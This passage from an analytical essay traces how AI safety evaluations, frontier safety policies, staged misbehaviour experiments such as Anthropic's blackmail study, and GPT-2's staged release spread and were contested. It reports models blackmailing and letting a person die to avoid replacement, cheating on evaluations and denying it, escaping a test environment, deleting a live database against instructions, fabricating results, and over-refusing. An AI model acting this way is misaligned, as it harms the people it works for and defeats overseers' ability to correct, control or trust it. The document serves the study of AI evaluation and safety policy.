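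Anyone can download Petri and change it. According to the release post for *Petri*, the UK's AI Security Institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since then. These are the main adopters that Anthropic has named. If a competitor used Petri on its own new models, that would be stronger evidence of a norm.

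Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better when they can. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this and 70 new scenarios, and a third version can run a model inside the same software it ordinarily runs in. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would regard its results as neutral. The decision to have an outsider design the first scaling policy followed the same reasoning.

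OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried a more direct comparison in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published the results that August. Anthropic used forerunners of Petri to look for reward hacking and for models that reported their users' misconduct to outsiders. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of whether models make up facts. This reduced their errors but made them less useful, much like answering "No comment" on TruthfulQA. The exercise set a striking example because few companies invite a rival to look for faults in their products, though both companies could choose what to test and publish.

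Most public information about the safety of AI models still comes from the companies that make them, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) noted. The security startup Gray Swan tried to change this on 1 December 2026 by launching the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using.

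OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With only 25 scenarios, small gaps near the top may mean little, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be luck. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) was among the articles that covered the ranking within days. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. It is too early to know whether the companies at the bottom will respond.

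### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Most of these tests measure how a model tends to behave, while dangerous-capability evaluations measure what it could do if someone wanted it to cause harm or if it set out to cause harm itself.

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind (Filan, 2024, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*), founded ARC Evals in 2022. The group later took the name METR. Barnes (2023), in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, argued that a developer might release a catastrophic system because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it knew the risk but expected a rival to do something just as dangerous. A good test would correct the mistaken belief. It could also ease the competitive pressure, because companies could all agree in advance to take certain precautions if a model passed a set threshold.

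Her group chose to test whether a model could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid being shut down. Many of the disasters they could imagine from the next few generations of models involved a model doing these things. They connected a language model to a short program that let it run commands on a server, write out its reasoning, and delegate parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. They then gave it parts of the larger job, such as writing a message to trick someone or setting up a new server.

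Barnes showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the strongest public models of the time, trying to improve the program that was running it. The model sensibly prompted a copy of itself to find the relevant code. The copy ran a reasonable search that returned nothing, but it reported matches and made up a summary of them. The model also tended to delete the files on its own server. Barnes found these failures reassuring, but noted that a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself.

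These tests were expensive and partly subjective. The researchers could not let a model defraud real people, so somebody had to make up the victims' replies. Often somebody also had to judge whether the model had succeeded. The researchers sometimes corrected a model's mistake to see how much further the model would get. Barnes thought the expense reasonable for companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but she worried more about the subjectivity, because an auditor might favour a company it liked.

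OpenAI gave the group early access to GPT-4. The model's system card, published in March 2023, reported that the testers had found it ineffective at replicating itself. They had not trained it further for the task, which a determined attacker might do. In a famous episode from the tests, GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring casual help, that it was not a robot. An essay by the former US intelligence officer James Nicolay in Diplomatic Courier (2026) describes this as GPT-4 hiring and deceiving a person in a test of "autonomous action". But Barnes's testers gave the model a lot of help, so the episode is better evidence that it could think of a useful lie than that it could carry out a plan alone.

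DeepMind stated the idea more formally in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023). The paper proposed testing what a model can do and whether it is inclined to use those abilities for harm, then using the results to decide whether to train it further, release it or guard it more closely. Its co-authors included Barnes's former colleague Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, both then at OpenAI; Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark; and Paul Christiano. One early reader was alarmed by the whole approach, which meant building something that might be extremely dangerous and then checking how dangerous it was.

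A test of this kind can show that a model can do something, but it is much harder to show that it can't, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model. Anthropic's founders acknowledged this in their recorded conversation. Developers have started to test more aggressively for what a model could be made to do. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, which would allow anyone to modify it, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method but took no position on whether the company should release the model.

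Cheating has made evaluation results harder to interpret. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test that gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and checked how they got their answers. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or taking the answers from the testing software. Strong warnings reduced the cheating but did not end it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking, all five cheated and most denied it when asked.

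A model that cheats on an evaluation gets credit for a skill it may not have, though the ability to break into testing software is also worrying. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, carried out an independent investigation, which one of the investigators described on Planned Obsolescence. Barnes had wanted someone to have the job of working out whether AI systems were becoming dangerous. By 2026 people had that job, but outsiders still mostly relied on the companies for access.

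People also disagree about whom the results are supposed to persuade. In an exchange reproduced in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, the campaigner Holly Elmore argued that people had once expected alarming results to shock lawmakers into action, and that no scientific finding would replace advocacy. Jim Babcock replied that experts also need such tests to understand the current situation. The two claims are compatible, but if Elmore is right, a test needs an accompanying policy for what will happen when a model passes.

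### Who copied whom

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. One of Anthropic's founders said in a recorded company conversation that the team "got cloned almost immediately".

People who had worked in the area disputed this when a transcript of the conversation appeared online. One commenter recalled being on the team that came up with the idea of dangerous-capability evaluations in spring 2022, and credited it mainly to Barnes and Leung. According to the commenter, all three leading companies started work on such evaluations that summer. The commenter said the idea might have come from Anthropic, but had seen no sign of it. The commenter also did not think any other company had a close copy of the Frontier Red Team.

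The commenter was probably Kokotajlo, judging from matching details. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he said he had written strategy documents there on the importance of testing for dangerous capabilities. He later resigned over OpenAI's approach to safety, so he has little reason to flatter the company.

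Another commenter remembered the details differently, with Leung proposing the evaluations in April 2022 and Barnes starting her group in June, but knew of no team publicly doing the work by August. Every account includes the same few people, who moved between companies or wrote papers together. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in October 2023 to test for catastrophic risks, which the founder may have had in mind. The team resembled Anthropic's, but OpenAI had been discussing the underlying idea for more than a year.

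The founders were closer to the truth in their other claim, that the three most prominent AI companies all had scaling policies "a few months" after Anthropic published its own. Anthropic's policy appeared in September 2023, OpenAI's in December and Google DeepMind's the following May. In a forum post, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, an OpenAI employee called the policy the team would write "our version of an RSP", using the abbreviation for Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

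That is good evidence that OpenAI's staff compared their policy with the existing idea, but the idea was not only Anthropic's. In early 2023, Barnes had publicly proposed writing a set of standards, persuading some friendly companies to sign up, and then asking governments to make the standards compulsory. Anthropic was one of those companies. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November.

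Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted policies that link tests to precautions, but the other two companies did not copy Anthropic's system of levels. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI rated each type of risk from low to critical, and Google DeepMind listed "critical capability levels". Anthropic probably made the idea easier for the others to accept by showing that a company could operate under such a policy. It is much less likely that they would have had no such policies without Anthropic.

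### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Frontier safety policies commit a company to taking certain precautions if its model can do a certain thing. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by METR's policy director, calls these conditional red lines. A company can accept such a commitment even if it thinks the danger is remote. One of Anthropic's founders said this made it much easier to talk to sceptics, who could agree to strict measures for a situation they did not expect to arise.

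The policies spread quickly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish one. They agreed to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. An online guide, EA Crux Project's *Evals & Red-teaming*, counts twelve major companies that have published such policies. If that count is complete, several of the sixteen have broken their promise.

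Once a company published a safety policy, outsiders could hold the company to it. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a critic complained that it had not provided the risk scorecard its policy called for. OpenAI later added a brief scorecard to the model's web page and eventually published the test results. It might have done so without the complaint, but the critic could tell the scorecard was missing only because OpenAI had published its policy.

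Governments then made some of this compulsory. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce serious risks. California passed a law the following month that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines. This is close to what Barnes had planned. But California lets companies decide how strict their frameworks are, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

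### Anthropic's retreat

Anthropic's original policy committed it to stop training or releasing stronger models if its precautions fell behind. One founder thought this gave every team in the company a reason to care about safety, because "if we don't make progress on safety, we're gonna block". Another admitted that choosing the tests and thresholds had been much harder than expected, because there was a large grey area between models that were clearly safe and those that were clearly dangerous.

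On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer committed it to stop regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if it held back alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In an essay for Diplomatic Courier, Nicolay quotes both statements and describes the change as abandoning the commitment that had defined Anthropic since its founding. That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic adopted the policy more than two years after it was founded, but the commitment was the policy's most demanding part.

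Anthropic's argument has some force. Suppose that pausing brings a benefit *b* if the other developers also pause, and does harm *c* if they don't, because the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. If *q* is the chance that the others will join in, a pause is worthwhile only when

*q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If the harm of pausing alone is three times as large as the benefit of pausing together, the company must be more than 75% sure that its competitors will pause too. This is a simplification, since a pause might also alarm governments into acting or give safety researchers more time. But it shows why a company could sincerely support a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone.

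The same calculation applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. Anthropic hoped other companies would follow its example, and they did publish policies. But publishing a policy is easy and gives competitors almost no evidence of whether a company would really stop. Barnes had expected tests to ease the pressure to keep up with rivals by letting companies agree on when to act, but the companies wrote separate policies with different thresholds, and none could reliably make the others keep their word.

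Some commitments depend less on what competitors do. In the same week, the Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's contracts unless the company accepted wider military use of its models, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Even if a competitor took the work, Anthropic would have kept its own models out of it. But a company that pauses development alone may not prevent the danger that the pause is meant to avert, because another developer's model could still cause it.

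## Staged experiments that show models misbehaving

People more readily accept strict rules for dangerous models if they can picture what such a model might do. Some of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed had asked for examples from existing systems. Few existed, so some safety researchers set out to produce their own.

Researchers put a model in an invented situation, or train a fault into it, and record what happens. This turns a prediction about future systems into an event with characters and a transcript, which a journalist can summarize in a sentence. The drawback is that the researchers set up most of what happens.

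### Model organisms

Biologists often study a disease by giving it to mice. In 2023, a team at Anthropic borrowed biology's term "model organism" for an AI model that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the post that set out the idea, acknowledged that there was almost no strong empirical evidence for the most worrying kinds of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its designers did not intend and misleads them about it. Safety researchers were choosing projects based largely on philosophical arguments.

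One proposed experiment involves a model whose judge likes short answers and knows no Spanish. Researchers would train the model to please this judge, then ask it to translate a text into Spanish. A short, wrong translation would be a small, harmless example of a system that had learned to satisfy its judge instead of doing the job.

Staged examples of misbehavior serve two purposes. Researchers can vary the training to see what causes the fault, then test which safety methods detect or remove it. If ordinary training removed a planted fault every time, that would be evidence against the danger. Researchers can also use the examples to persuade. The team expected that safety might one day require companies and governments to make expensive sacrifices, such as a pause in building larger models. It wanted "undeniable evidence" like the evidence that had convinced scientists about damage to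 the ozone layer and made an international treaty possible. It also thought time was short, because the discussions then starting between companies and governments might soon settle policy.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, described two purposes for model organisms in a 2024 talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. If developers learn to make a convincing case that an advanced system is safe, Hubinger argued, model organisms will provide test cases for that argument. If they don't, somebody will need concrete examples to explain why the systems are frightening enough to justify "pausing or taking some other drastic action".

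The two purposes call for different experiments. The 2023 post described four degrees of realism. In the least realistic experiments, researchers train or instruct a model to misbehave, which shows only that it can misbehave. In the other three, in increasing order of realism, the fault appears in a set-up chosen to encourage it, in ordinary training, or despite training meant to prevent it. The team planned to give the model a lot of help at first, which it called "spoonfeeding", and gradually withdraw it. It said a new demonstration could take a day, given a good idea. But only the more realistic experiments can show how likely a fault is to arise by accident.

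### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic first described the best-known staged experiment in May 2025, in the 120-page safety report it published with its model Claude Opus 4. According to Fortune (2025), the phrase "resorted to blackmail" appeared in headlines about the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety measures than any of its earlier models.

A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study that put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers through similar scenarios. Each model worked for a fictional company and could read its email, which showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. The researchers arranged the story so that the model could either accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

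*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other scenarios, models leaked company secrets to a competitor. In the most extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models did so when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

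Anthropic acknowledged that the lethal scenario was "extremely contrived" and that its experiments had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real assistant would usually have better options, such as raising an objection. But it also concluded that the similar results across models from different companies pointed to a "more fundamental risk", and that models had misbehaved deliberately because they "calculated it as the optimal path". Readers could take the results as a warning about contrived tests or as a discovery about the nature of AI, and headlines mostly presented them as a discovery.

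The percentages are easy to misread. How often a model blackmails anyone in practice depends on two quantities:

*P*(blackmail) = *P*(situation) × *P*(blackmail | situation)

Anthropic measured how often models attempted blackmail in a situation it designed, but not how often such situations arise in real use. If an assistant met one once in ten million conversations, a blackmail rate of 96% would mean about one attempt per ten million conversations. Nobody knows how often attempts would occur in real use, and they could become more frequent as companies give models more access to their email and files.

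### An audience of officials

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told Gideon Lewis-Kraus of the *New Yorker* that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The employee said the results had to be "visceral enough to land with people" and make the risk real to those who had never considered it. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the remark on his blog. The persuasive aim is unusually well documented, because the 2023 post had already listed policymakers among the people to be informed, and Hubinger had made a similar case in 2024. The remark alone would be fairly weak evidence of the study's purpose, since it came from one unnamed employee after the event.

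*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was meant to get other researchers to take up its problems, but the audience now included officials. They can order companies to test for a danger, so a study can succeed with them even if no other laboratory copies it. But officials are less able than machine learning researchers to judge the study. A researcher would ask how many versions of the scenario the team had tried, while a minister may remember only the 96% figure. Collins described this danger when he said that science looks more decisive from further away.

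Officials also have political loyalties. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to shape regulation to its own advantage (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By April 2026, Sacks was co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and was attacking the blackmail study itself, using it as an argument against Anthropic. He complained in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result".

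In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answered the general charge that AI companies invent dangers for profit by pointing out that Dario Amodei was discussing in 2013, years before Anthropic existed, the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. This is good evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere, but sincere researchers can still stage an unrepresentative experiment.

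*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how ordinary readers react to such material. The researchers surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read extracts from three articles on severe risks from AI, apparently including Anthropic's account of the blackmail study. Afterwards, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe, which is a problem for companies whose safety policies depend on tests. However, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in a fixed order, so the questions themselves may explain part of the drop in confidence. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about people losing control of AI, which is the subject of the blackmail study.

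### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published the most thorough criticism of this kind of work, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The institute tests models for the British government, so its staff belonged to the audience Anthropic was trying to reach. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with people's intentions, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

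Those attempts seemed successful at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which observers took for an invented phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for other chimpanzees in the African jungle. But when Terrace recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One 16-sign "sentence" just repeated a request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

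Summerfield and colleagues saw similar conditions in AI. The claim was exciting, a small and close-knit group of researchers had reasons to expect it to be true, and people readily see intentions in anything that behaves a little like a person. Summerfield and colleagues made four complaints, which apply to the blackmail study to different degrees.

Memorable anecdotes spread without their context. The story of GPT-4 deceiving a TaskRabbit worker, for example, leaves out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Few of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues examined had been peer-reviewed, and many had appeared as blog posts. The complaint about anecdotes hardly applies to the blackmail study, because Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model and reported the rates, as Willison noted in June 2025.

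Many studies lacked controls and reported only that models sometimes fell short of perfect behaviour. Perfect behaviour is a poor standard of comparison, because a model can also go wrong through confusion or chance. In one study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although a blunder would look the same. Summerfield and colleagues suggested repeating such experiments with a harmless story. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. If it wavered as often as in the original experiment, the alarming result would be due more to the plot than to the model. Anthropic did compare some versions of its scenario, and *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* reports that rates of harmful behaviour changed with the details. This helps identify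 which details matter, but every version was still about a company and a threatened AI.

The hypotheses were weak because there was no agreement on what would distinguish scheming from following instructions. Researchers often gave a model a goal, left an unethical act as the only way to reach it, and called the model a schemer when it committed the act. Summerfield and colleagues' most damaging point about Anthropic's blackmail study is that its supplementary material describes a scenario that closed off alternatives and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment showed that models could blackmail without a direct order, but gave little evidence of their tendency to do so elsewhere.

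Some of these papers describe models in loaded terms. The blackmail study described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", and another Anthropic paper used the word "pretending" 137 times. Summerfield and colleagues compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone. The distinction affects predictions, because a model that blackmails people to preserve itself should do so in many settings, while one that is continuing a thriller should stop when the setting no longer resembles one.

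Human-like language about AI may mislead the public less than critics fear. Hou and colleagues also gave 718 people neutral articles about AI, in versions with and without such language, and found little or no difference in how their views changed. But they measured only immediate reactions, and researchers need accurate terms even if the wording doesn't affect public views.

### Replications and real failures

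Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the reply that one occurrence is enough when the worst case would be a catastrophe. They answered that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, only repetition can show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. They are right that interpreting the behaviour takes more than one instance, but engineers investigate a crash without waiting for a pattern. An isolated failure is a reason to look further, even if it is a poor basis for a claim about AI in general.

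Another defence is that a model's motives matter less than its actions. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the blackmail study helps show how models act in different situations, and that even "hundreds of iterations" on a prompt do not make the result useless. A company that gives a model control of its email needs to know about this behaviour whether it comes from self-preservation or from following a carelessly written goal. Summerfield and colleagues found a merely obedient model much less worrying because its users can tell it what to do, but users can prevent the problem this way only if they foresee it.

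Later attempts to reproduce the results have had mixed success. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether a new way of prompting models to reason about ethics would reduce harmful actions in Anthropic's blackmail and espionage scenarios. The models did not commit the harmful acts even without the new prompting, so the test could not show whether it helped. They refused outright in the espionage scenario, but some of their answers in the blackmail scenario broke off before a clear refusal. The original result may have depended on details of the set-up, or developers may have trained newer models to behave better in such situations.

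In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had fixed the behaviour in Claude (Fortune, 2026). The experiment had therefore changed Anthropic's own product, whatever its effect on policymakers. But a scenario becomes less informative once it is famous and developers have trained against it, because a model may do well on the test and still fail in a situation that nobody has written about.

The best answer to the complaint about controls came in November 2026, from researchers who started with real accidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of harm by AI agents and rebuilt 96 of the incidents as offline simulations. For each one they also built a matched control, identical except that it lacked the hazard blamed in the report. The effect of the hazard is then the difference between two rates:

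*τ* = *P*(harm | hazard present) − *P*(harm | hazard removed)

In one of the incidents, from July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the simulation, current models wiped the data in about half of the runs when the program's tests used the live database, and in none of 15 runs when the tests used a temporary one, so *τ* was about 0.5. Across all the incidents, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of the controls. These rates do not show how often agents fail in general, because Wang and colleagues started from incidents in which an agent had already failed.

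This is strong evidence that models cause harm in ordinary use, but it gives little support to the blackmail scenario. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In these, the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. When Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm became less frequent for all five models, falling to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model trying to cause harm would have no reason to heed such a warning. The failures that researchers can now document best are closer to carelessness than to the plotting that made headlines. They are less dramatic to describe to a minister, but perhaps more useful, because a company can apply the remedy at once.

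### Who adopted the method

Academics have adopted both the scenarios and the vocabulary. *TrustMI* (2026), a paper on controlling how far assistants trust their users, includes Anthropic's blackmail and leaking scenarios in its standard tests of six open models. Like *Narration-of-Thought*, it uses them to measure something the researchers wanted to change. Researchers can use the scenarios this way without believing that models will blackmail people in real offices.

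The term "model organism" also spread. Longterm Wiki's *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* summarises a 2025 paper that creates controlled examples of misbehaviour to study its causes. Later posts that link to Anthropic's 2023 proposal include Open Philanthropy's list of safety research it wanted to fund and the AI Security Institute's list of research areas, though a link is not an endorsement. The institute also relies on Anthropic's Petri, so its staff evidently object only to badly controlled staging.

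Anthropic subtitled its study "How LLMs could be insider threats", and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) has a category called the "agentic insider threat". The phrase may not come from Anthropic, since security specialists have long worried about disloyal employees. The survey's definition has the weakness that Summerfield and colleagues complained of. It covers only agents that behave correctly in every test before release, so no such test could count against the claim that a particular model is an insider threat.

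There is less evidence that rival AI companies copied the blackmail study. Anthropic tested the rivals' models without needing their agreement, and the results gave those companies reason to check for the behaviour but also not to draw attention to it.

### Persuading and finding out

Anthropic's team recognised from the start a "tradeoff" between demonstrating a problem and studying how it arises naturally. A demonstration is finished once the model misbehaves, but researchers studying how the misbehaviour arises learn just as much from the versions in which the model behaved well.

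Suppose only one invented scenario in a hundred would lead a model to blackmail somebody. A team that tried 200 unrelated scenarios would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of finding at least one that worked. A team that revised a single prompt and learned from each draft should do even better. The team could then run the successful scenario 100 times and report a blackmail rate of 96%. That rate would be correct for that scenario, but readers would not learn that models had behaved well in nearly all the others.

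The 2023 post contained an argument that could have prevented this. It argued that the work would make people safer whether or not the results were alarming, because if models were very hard to make misbehave, that would suggest alignment was easier than expected. This holds only if researchers report the difficulty. If a team revises its prompt until the model resorts to blackmail, then publishes only the blackmail, readers see evidence of danger without learning how hard the behavior was to produce.

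Summerfield and colleagues recommended registering predictions in advance and working with people who expect the opposite result. *Narration-of-Thought* had registered its predictions, including what it would conclude if no model misbehaved, so it had a result to report when none did. A team that wants an example to describe to policymakers has less use for scenarios in which the model accepts its replacement. It could still publish them alongside the one in which the model misbehaves, and say how many drafts each took. Had that been done, the story would have been less striking, but Sacks could not have presented the number of drafts as a secret that discredited it.

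## Two comparison cases: GPT-2's staged release and the Gender Shades audits

It is hard to tell what Anthropic's blackmail study changed at other companies, because they all had their own reasons to stop their models from threatening people. Influence is easier to trace in two earlier projects. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, hoping other developers would learn to do the same. In 2018, two researchers published the error rates of three companies' face analysis software in "Gender Shades", and a later audit compared those companies with two that the researchers had not named.

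### OpenAI's publication experiment

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. AI researchers commonly shared a new model's weights, the parameter values it had learned in training, so that others could run it and build on it. OpenAI shared only the weights of a version about 8% as large. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might misuse the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam.

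OpenAI also wanted to set an example. It expected AI researchers to need publication norms eventually and hoped its decision would serve as a case study, though it was "not sure" the decision was right. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that people building very advanced AI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

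These statements date from the year of the release, so persuasion was almost certainly an aim. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei co-wrote the announcement and later helped found Anthropic. In Anthropic's recorded conversation, one founder remembers the launch as a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" they did together, and the company they started afterward as another, much larger one.

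In May, OpenAI turned the delay into a procedure called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions while sharing the biggest ones with outside researchers studying the dangers. After each step, it could stop if the results were bad.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
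| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University produced the credibility scores by surveying people about text from the different versions. The August model scored 0.65 points higher than the May one, but the full model added only another 0.19. This small gain made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A Middlebury Institute team that studies terrorism found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

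Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI still completed its sequence of GPT-2 releases to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". The last stage of the delay can hardly have protected anyone, so its main remaining purpose was to persuade other developers by example.

### Objections and imitators

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, objected within weeks in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang thought secrecy made sense for technologies that do physical damage, such as nuclear weapons, but not for ones that deceive. Zhang argued that Photoshop did little harm to society because everyone knows people can fake photographs. Readers would learn to doubt machine-written text in the same way. Zhang also feared that other laboratories would follow OpenAI and stop sharing their work, and suggested that OpenAI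 commit to a release date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

The practical objection was that others could build the model themselves. Shevlane argues in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis with a chapter on GPT-2, that staged release depends on coordination. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) estimated that anyone could train such a model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error.

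The estimate was accurate. That August, *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students with no experience of language modelling had reproduced the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing provided by Google. They released their version, arguing that large language models were the best tools for detecting text that such models had generated. They had adapted the code of Grover, a model whose developers had followed OpenAI's example and withheld its largest version.

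The public therefore got a model of GPT-2's size and roughly its quality about six months after the announcement. OpenAI delayed public access to such a model by at most those six months, because it was still withholding its own when the students released theirs.

Some developers did copy OpenAI. In its August update, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and Grover's developers, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had explicitly adopted similar approaches. The best evidence of imitation comes from another company, AI21 Labs, which released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and explained that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. OpenAI had originally given 345 million as the size of the GPT-2 model it released in May.

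Connor Leahy, a student who had also tried to reproduce GPT-2, decided against publishing the result after discussing it with others. In a post called *Addendum*, Leahy reported that OpenAI had helped test the copy, which turned out to be much weaker than the original. Leahy still thought somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would undermine the case for caution. This is a clear example of persuasion, but Leahy gave up little by withholding a weak model. The following year, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group that released open alternatives to OpenAI's next model.

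OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, most of which did not release their versions. But a single release was enough to end the delay. If six groups each independently had a 90% chance of withholding their model, there would be only a 53% chance that all six would do so (0.9⁶).

Even people who sympathised with the staged release doubted its immediate value. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had welcomed *Concrete Problems* in 2016, approved of gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little because GPT-2 was easy to copy, but she expected future developers to consider staged releases.

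### Safety and commercial secrecy

A few developers later staged their releases too. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as a method some experts still recommended, and reports that Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company let people use the model on its own servers before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

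Withholding weights became much more common than staging their release. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an online interface in 2020 and never published its weights. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. Not all of this secrecy should be counted as adoption of the norm OpenAI tried to set in 2019.

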